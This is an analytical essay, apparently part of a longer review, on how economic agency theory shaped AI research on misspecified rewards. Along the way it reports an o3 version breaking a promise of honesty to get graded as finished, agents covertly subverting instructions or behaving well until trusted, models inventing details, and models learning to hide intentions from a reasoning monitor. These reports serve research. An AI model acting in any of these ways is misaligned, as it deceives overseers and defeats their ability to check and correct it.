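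The experiments of Gao, Pan and Højmark and their colleagues don't vary the number of tools, so they can't test Wang and Huang's prediction that an agent with more tools will neglect unevaluated qualities more. Wang and Huang propose a test with tool sets of different sizes, but extra tools can also make a job harder, which might lower quality whatever the reward. To separate the two effects, a researcher could train a coding agent to pass tests, once with five tools and once with fifty, and have programmers rate how readable its code is. The programmers would also rate code that the same model wrote with five and with fifty tools before this training. If readability fell as much from five tools to fifty before the training as after it, the reward wouldn't be the cause.

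## What AI research took from the economics

AI papers on flawed rewards often call the developer the principal and the AI system the agent, but fewer use the economic models behind those terms. Some derive a theorem or a prediction from agency theory, while others cite it only as background.

### Why contracts and rewards have gaps

Later papers usually trace the connection to *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist who later co-wrote the theorem about incomplete proxies, and Gillian Hadfield, who works in law and economics. They start from the complete contingent contract, an enforceable agreement that sets the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world. Such a contract would align the two sides perfectly, but people can rarely if ever write one. For example, an order for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday at $200 looks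 complete, but it leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

Economists and legal scholars have collected reasons why contracts have gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield pair each reason with a reason why reward functions go wrong.

| Why contracts are incomplete | Why rewards are misspecified |
|---|---|
| Nobody can think of every contingency | Designers overlook side effects |
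| Working out and drafting terms is costly | Engineering and design are costly |
| Courts can't verify some things, or the parties can't describe them | Nobody knows how to train a system on some things |
| The parties plan to renegotiate | The designer plans to revise the reward |
| The parties expect a court to fill the gaps | The designer expects a third party to fill the gaps |
| One side gains by hiding information or staying vague | The designer withholds information from the system, or the system protects its existing reward |

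"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" concludes that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", so designers should plan for them instead of treating each one as a mistake.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield acknowledge that the parallel with strategic behavior is the loosest, because a machine doesn't bargain over its reward. The parallel with renegotiation is more useful, since it gives a reason to leave a reward incomplete on purpose: a designer who expects to learn more after release can revise the reward then. Changing an employee's contract usually means paying her to agree, and they suggest that a powerful AI system might also have to be "bought out" of its old reward. The first reward would then affect what the designer has to offer the system for every later correction.

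### Four paragraphs on multitasking

The 2018 paper covers the multitask model in four paragraphs, without equations. It retells the cases of the teacher and the repair shop, then applies the lesson to machines. Fetching coffee is really two tasks, fetching the coffee and not hurting anyone in the break room, though a designer may think of it as one. Driving also has several parts. It is fairly easy to reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but hard to reward it for accommodating other drivers so that traffic flows.

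Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw two pieces of advice from the economics of multitask moral hazard. The developer of a self-driving car may have to reward speed less than she could, so that a much less reliable reward for cooperative driving still has an effect. Sometimes she should also leave an easily measured outcome out of the reward altogether, because she can't reward other important outcomes.

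The advice about speed needs a different justification for a car than for a kitchen contractor. In the 1991 model, the homeowner keeps both rates low because a high rate on a noisy measure exposes the contractor to risk, but that reason doesn't apply to a car. If the car maximizes a weighted sum, weights of ¼ on speed and 1 on cooperation produce the same driving as weights of 1 and 4, so the developer only has to get the ratio right. This is ordinary reward design. The advice matters more when she can't measure cooperation at all and a KL penalty makes the overall strength of the reward affect the driving.

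Leaving speed out of the reward works only if the car would drive sensibly anyway, perhaps because it has learned from recordings of human drivers. Holmström and Milgrom's proof depends on the equivalent condition for the contractor, but that condition doesn't appear in the four paragraphs.

### The vase and the unwritten terms

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield say their core contribution is a different idea, that contracts work despite their gaps because courts, customs and shared expectations fill them. Economists had themselves been slow to take this idea from legal scholars.

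"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" gives the example of a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room. If somebody later puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over, because the reward covers only boxes. A human mover with the same written contract would walk around the vase. Her contract also includes unwritten terms, and she knows that if she broke the vase, she might have to pay for it, lose the job, get a bad reputation or feel ashamed.

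"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" proposes that AI systems learn to predict which actions a community would condemn in a given situation, and treat that condemnation as a penalty. According to the paper, giving a robot a list of norms would be as impossible as writing a complete contract. For example, a robot carrying boxes should normally avoid knocking over a vase, but if the boxes contain equipment for trauma patients, nobody may care about the vase, unless it is sacred to those patients.

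This idea helps to explain why a contractor might do good work without a bonus, which the multitask model takes for granted. But Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want AI to follow norms as well as predict them. In the experiment by Højmark and colleagues, a late version of o3 presumably knew that people disapprove of broken promises, yet it usually broke its promise of honesty when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task.

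The vase example comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a list of research problems by Dario Amodei and colleagues. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also cite that paper for its categories of accident, such as side effects and reward hacking. They don't credit it with using agency theory, and the comparison with a hired mover is their own.

### From King Midas to a theorem

The computer scientist Stuart Russell had published the central idea of the theorem about incomplete proxies by 2014, without connecting it to economics. Russell (2014), *Of myths and moonshine*, appeared on the website Edge in a discussion of *The Myth Of AI*, by Lanier (2014). Russell warned that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables it can affect will often push the others to extremes, which is a disaster if people care about one of them. He compared this to the stories of King Midas,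 the sorcerer's apprentice and the genie in the lamp. The longer extract in AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell’s description of AI risk* mentions utility functions, but not contracts, pay or any economist. A set of slides by Russell makes the same point about omitted human values, using the same three stories.

Russell claimed only that this happens "often", but *dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, replied that even this isn't obviously true. It is likely when the system has to push some variable to an unusual value, but less clear when an ordinary value will do. A heating system that only has to bring a room to about 20 degrees can stop once it gets there. As the post's title implies, though, requiring precision can make the system dangerous again, because one that must keep the room as close to 20 degrees as possible can always use more resources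 to reduce the remaining error.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell gave exact conditions where earlier work had said "often". They cite Kerr for the observation that small changes in incentives can have surprising results, and Manheim and Garrabrant on Goodhart's law. On why contracts are incomplete, they cite the 2018 paper and three older works on law and economics. Their 36 references don't include Holmström and Milgrom, or Baker.

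Their proofs don't use contract theory either. Apart from the exchange of resources between attributes, they are standard mathematics about continuous functions. The most recognizably economic part is the rule that all attributes should end up equally sensitive. This is the textbook rule for spending a budget, under which the last dollar should do as much good on one item as on any other. It doesn't come from the study of incentives.

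The theorem's connection to Russell is easier to document. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell open with King Midas, cite Russell's 2019 book and thank him for his advice. Neth quotes the 2014 remark to explain the intuition behind the theorem. However, Hadfield-Menell had summarized the multitask model in print two years before the theorem appeared, so it may have influenced him even though he and Zhuang don't cite it.

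### Economics in the papers of 2026

Wang and Huang most clearly derive their work from the multitask model, and they call the 1991 paper the foundational result. The other 2026 papers draw on other parts of economics. In their paper on reward shaping, Wang and colleagues describe training as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a choice and a follower responds as well as it can. The leader chooses a reward, and the language model is the follower. In an appendix, they restate this in terms of contracts, treating the reward model as the contract and the upper limit on rewards as a limit on pay. There they also call the 2018 paper "mostly a conceptual framework" and cite a 1979 paper by Holmström on moral hazard, but not the multitask model.

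The translation from economics to AI leaves out the cost of the reward. An employer has to pay what a contract promises, whereas a developer can promise a model any reward without paying anything. In Wang and colleagues' example of the politically slanted model, the best reward with a cap of 3 gives the user an average value of 1.69. Raising the cap to 6 would increase this to about 1.98, close to the maximum of 2. Nothing in the example limits the reward, so the developer has to choose the cap herself, based on how much reward hacking she fears. The paper therefore finds the best shape for a reward of a given strength, without determining what that strength should be.

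Malenfant derives his predictions from Holmström's theory of teams. In his game, each agent can pay a fee to look for the hazard threatening its partner. When both agents act freely, the theory gives two thresholds for this fee. Below 0.30, both agents do better if both look than if neither does. Above 0.15, each would gain by answering its own question while the other still paid to look. GPT-5.6 Sol looked 99 percent of the time at a fee of 0.15, 70 percent at 0.30 and 4 percent at 0.40. It mostly kept cooperating where the theory predicts free riding, although it had followed its own payoff almost exactly when its partner's behavior was fixed.

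In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) use the economics mainly to reclassify known behavior. They describe a lead model that hands out subtasks and can't see everything the other models see or do. They use "moral hazard" for cases where one of those models secretly works against its instructions, and "adverse selection" for cases where it behaves well until it has gained trust. In economics, adverse selection is a problem in which the agent hides what type it is. They consider the AI safety terms "covert subversion" and "deferred subversion" unnecessary.

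Rauba and colleagues give the example of a mine owner who can't see how hard a miner works. A bonus of $100 for a good find raises the owner's expected profit from $1,000 to about $1,433. The miner has only one task in this model, so paying for results works. If the miner could also save time by neglecting the tunnel supports, the owner might do best under the multitask model to pay no bonus at all. Rauba and colleagues cite the 2018 paper when discussing how hard it is to say what counts as a contract with a language model, but they don't cite Holmström, and they leave the design of actual incentives to future research.

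Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan use the 1991 model only as background. They compare its substitutes and complements to the way qualities of an output interact in their own model, but they prove their results about combining AI systems without relying on the 1991 model.

### A reward model as a regulator

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, get testable predictions from the economics of regulation. They treat a language model as a firm and its reward model as the regulator. "Rent" is the part of the reward that true quality doesn't justify. They trained small Qwen and Llama models against small reward models from the same families, and used two larger reward models to judge true quality. Between 41 and 66 percent of the final gain in the proxy score was rent. Quality stopped improving but hardly fell, which they attribute to the KL penalty.

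One prediction was that a firm invests in whatever its regulator pays for. Neither reward model could distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. The Qwen reward model gave higher scores for confident details, and the Llama reward model did the same for displays of diligence, such as explaining how to look something up. The researchers then asked the trained models factual questions and questions about studies, laws and companies that don't exist.

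| Language model | Reward model | Correct answers | Questions left unanswered | Invented details about nonexistent things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None yet | 41% | 10% | 83% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 35% | 10% | 97% |
| Qwen | Llama | 21% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | None yet | 35% | 21% | 95% |
| Llama | Qwen | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Llama | Llama | 2% | 98% | 30% |

Both proxies omitted accuracy, and accuracy fell in all four trained models. It fell by 5 or 6 percentage points with the Qwen reward model, but by 20 or 33 with the Llama one. The harm therefore depended on how the rewarded behavior affected accuracy, as the multitask model would suggest. Models trained with the Llama reward model also made things up much less often, since a model that only explains where to look has few opportunities to do so. Wang, Du and colleagues didn't derive this experiment from the multitask model, though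 they cite Wang and Huang's version of that model as a theoretical counterpart to their measure of rent.

They also tested whether frequent small penalties work better than rare large ones. Each answer had some chance of an audit, which replaced the proxy score with the quality score and fined any rent above a tolerance. The economist Gary Becker's theory of punishment predicts that deterrence won't change if the probability of an audit times the fine stays the same. With that product fixed, raising the audit rate from 2 to 20 percent improved the trained model's win rate, as judged by other language models, by about 4 percentage points.

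Some of this improvement may not come from deterrence. An audit removes the rent from an answer's score even if there is no fine, so the expected penalty for each unit of rent above the tolerance is the audit rate plus the expected fine. Raising the audit rate from 0.02 to 0.2 increases this penalty even when the expected fine doesn't change. This comparison therefore isn't a clean test of Becker's theory, though frequent audits may still be a good policy.

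### What the economics added to Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law implies that a proxy may fail but doesn't specify when. In the multitask model, rewarding one activity does damage when doing more of it makes another activity harder for the agent and the principal values that other activity enough. AI researchers mostly rediscovered this condition. In the theorem about incomplete proxies, the activities compete for the world's resources, and in Karwowski and colleagues' model they compete for a limited number of visits. Wang and Huang took the condition directly from the economics.

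AI researchers have made much less use of complements. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell exclude them by assuming that more of any attribute always uses more resources. A developer who followed the 1991 model would look for measurable qualities that tend to improve unmeasured ones too, and reward these measurable qualities more strongly.

The economists' second addition is a formula for the best incentive strength. AI researchers have derived their own substitutes from the geometry of rewards, not from contracts. Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule and Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty both weaken optimization when the proxy is less reliable, and they summarize the proxy's flaws in one number, an angle or a correlation. The 1991 formula also requires information that these rules don't use, namely how strongly a measured activity competes with an unmeasured one and how much the principal values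 what she would lose. A developer could estimate the combined effect by optimizing slightly and then having people assess everything the developer cares about, as in the school district's trial of a small bonus.

AI researchers have hardly used the argument for offering no reward at all, though it has been available to them since at least 2018, when Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield repeated it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's worst-case result, that the principal should switch the agent off immediately, is only superficially similar, because a contractor on a fixed fee still remodels the kitchen, while an agent that is off produces nothing.

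Work on monitoring offers a closer match. Wang, Du and colleagues cite a finding by Bowen Baker and colleagues that training a model against a monitor of its written reasoning teaches it to hide its intentions. A developer who can detect suspicious reasoning may therefore do better to leave it out of the reward, so that she can still detect it. The danger here is manipulation of the measure, as at Wells Fargo, rather than competition for effort, as with the teacher.

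The economics also offers remedies other than better measurement. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield adapted one of them, ownership. They suggest rewarding an AI system for results that an owner would care about. For a system that labels photographs on a social network, these might include the network's size, advertising revenue, staff retention and press coverage. All of these probably suffered when Google's software labeled Black people as gorillas.

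Giving an AI system an owner's incentives amounts to measuring better. A shop's owner bears the loss when the shop's reputation declines, even if nobody has measured the decline, while an AI system responds only to losses that somebody includes in its reward. A single label also has so little effect on a company's revenue that training could hardly detect it.

AI researchers also rediscovered restrictions on what the agent may do. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell credit other AI researchers with the idea of limiting side effects, and don't mention Holmström and Milgrom's analysis of when to ban an employee's private activities. AI research doesn't seem to have used the economists' advice to sort tasks by how easily the principal can measure them. The audits in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* come from the economics of crime and tax evasion, not from work on multitask moral hazard.

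### A label or a guide

AI research arguably took mainly a label from the economics. Russell had the central idea in 2014 and explained it with fables. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield put more weight on norms than on incentives. The theorem that followed would still hold without any of its references to contracts, and the reward-shaping paper discusses contract design only in an appendix.

The evidence that the economics directed AI research comes more from the questions researchers asked than from the methods they used. The 2018 paper urged designers to expect gaps in their rewards and work around them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then asked how much harm such gaps cause, and one of their remedies, revising the proxy at intervals, corresponds to planned renegotiation in the earlier list. The two papers share an author, so the similarity is unlikely to be a coincidence. But Hadfield-Menell had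 been working since at least 2016 on systems that learn their objectives from people, so he might have reached the same remedy without the comparison to contracts.

Up to 2020, AI research seems to have taken mainly a label from economics, although the label helped people see incomplete rewards as a normal condition. By 2026 it was also using economic models. Malenfant's thresholds and the audit experiment both came from such models, and neither would have followed from Goodhart's law alone. However, those models concern teams and regulation. Of these papers, only Wang and Huang's derives its main results from the multitask model.
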